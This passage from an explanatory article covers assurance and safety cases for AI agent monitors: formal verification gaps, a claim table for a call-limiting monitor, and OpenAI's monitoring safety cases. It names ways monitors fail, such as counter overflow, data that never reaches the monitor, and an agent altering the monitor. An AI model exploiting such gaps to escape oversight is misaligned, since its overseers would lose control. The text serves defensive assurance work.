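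Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven assurance levels. The sixth requires a formal model of the security policy. The seventh adds formal descriptions of the product's functions and high-level design, with a proof that the two correspond. Both require developers to map the design to the whole implementation, but neither requires a formal proof that the code matches, so a monitor could reach the top level without one. Evaluators also try to break the product with the skill and resources of a highly capable attacker.

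### The missing link in an assurance case

An assurance case sets out why people should believe a claim about a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw assurance cases as diagrams that connect each claim to smaller claims and finally to evidence. CopilotVerifier can supply some of that evidence by labelling each proof goal with a plain description.

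"The monitor is formally verified" is a poor claim, because it hides the translation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend that each step of the argument be deductive, so that the smaller claims together imply the larger one. Where this is impossible, they want the gap acknowledged and given special attention. For "the agent makes at most 300 external calls per session", the smaller claims could be:

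| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| `step` never permits more than 300 calls | machine-checked proof |
| The source code gives the same verdict and next count as `step` in every reachable state | refinement proof, or tests of all 301 counts |
| The deployed binary behaves as the source code does | translation validation, or the same tests run on the binary |
| Every external call reaches the monitor, and a refusal stops it | traffic logs and tests after each software update |
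| The agent cannot change the monitor, its count or its settings | access controls and attempts to bypass them |

The case needs the second row to connect a theorem about Lean to a conclusion about C. A reviewer can ask for evidence for the claim in that row, and the 8-bit counter would refute it at count 255.

The fourth row needs fresh evidence whenever the surrounding software changes. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) documents 18 cases in which the surrounding framework still worked but relevant data did not reach the monitor or affect its decision. It proposes a small "canary" test, which sends known data through the system and checks that the monitor receives it and responds.

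A useful claim must also be falsifiable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops a case for a company called RobotCorp from an earlier one by Google DeepMind. The earlier case assumed that oversight designed for human employees would work well enough against an AI system. RobotCorp's case replaces that assumption, which no measurement could refute, with a claim that specifies how many attempts of a stated kind the checks must detect, at a false-positive rate the developers can work with.

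*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that small doubts add up when every claim gets a number, so a thorough case with many claims can score lower than a careless one. The 21% in the example would rise if the assessor also listed the compiler and the processor, even though the monitor would be no worse. Such totals are better for finding the weakest part of one case than for comparing cases by different teams.

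### AI developers' safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced in November that the company had introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also plans to require a separate monitoring safety case for each type of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that lacks an adequate one.

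The evidence OpenAI has described publicly mainly concerns detection. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the improved monitors caught suspicious behaviour in a simulation of an earlier incident involving the software platform Hugging Face. The first screening stage tolerates false alarms because later stages investigate them. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes this stage for further review, which lets it estimate how much the screen misses.

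These tests run the monitoring code together with the AI models that make the judgements, so they can expose some coding faults. Like all random tests, they are weak evidence about rare inputs. It is not yet clear whether OpenAI's monitoring safety cases must include a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the code is correct.

Such a claim would be worth making even for OpenAI's imperfect monitors. Their classifiers and language models will sometimes misjudge an action, so the two-channel bound does not apply to the monitors as a whole. But ordinary code decides which activity the monitors examine and who receives an alert, and engineers could specify and verify much of that code. Outside reviewers may soon be able to check it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that can give the firms access to source code and monitoring systems. One of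 the firms, METR, will assess OpenAI's monitoring.
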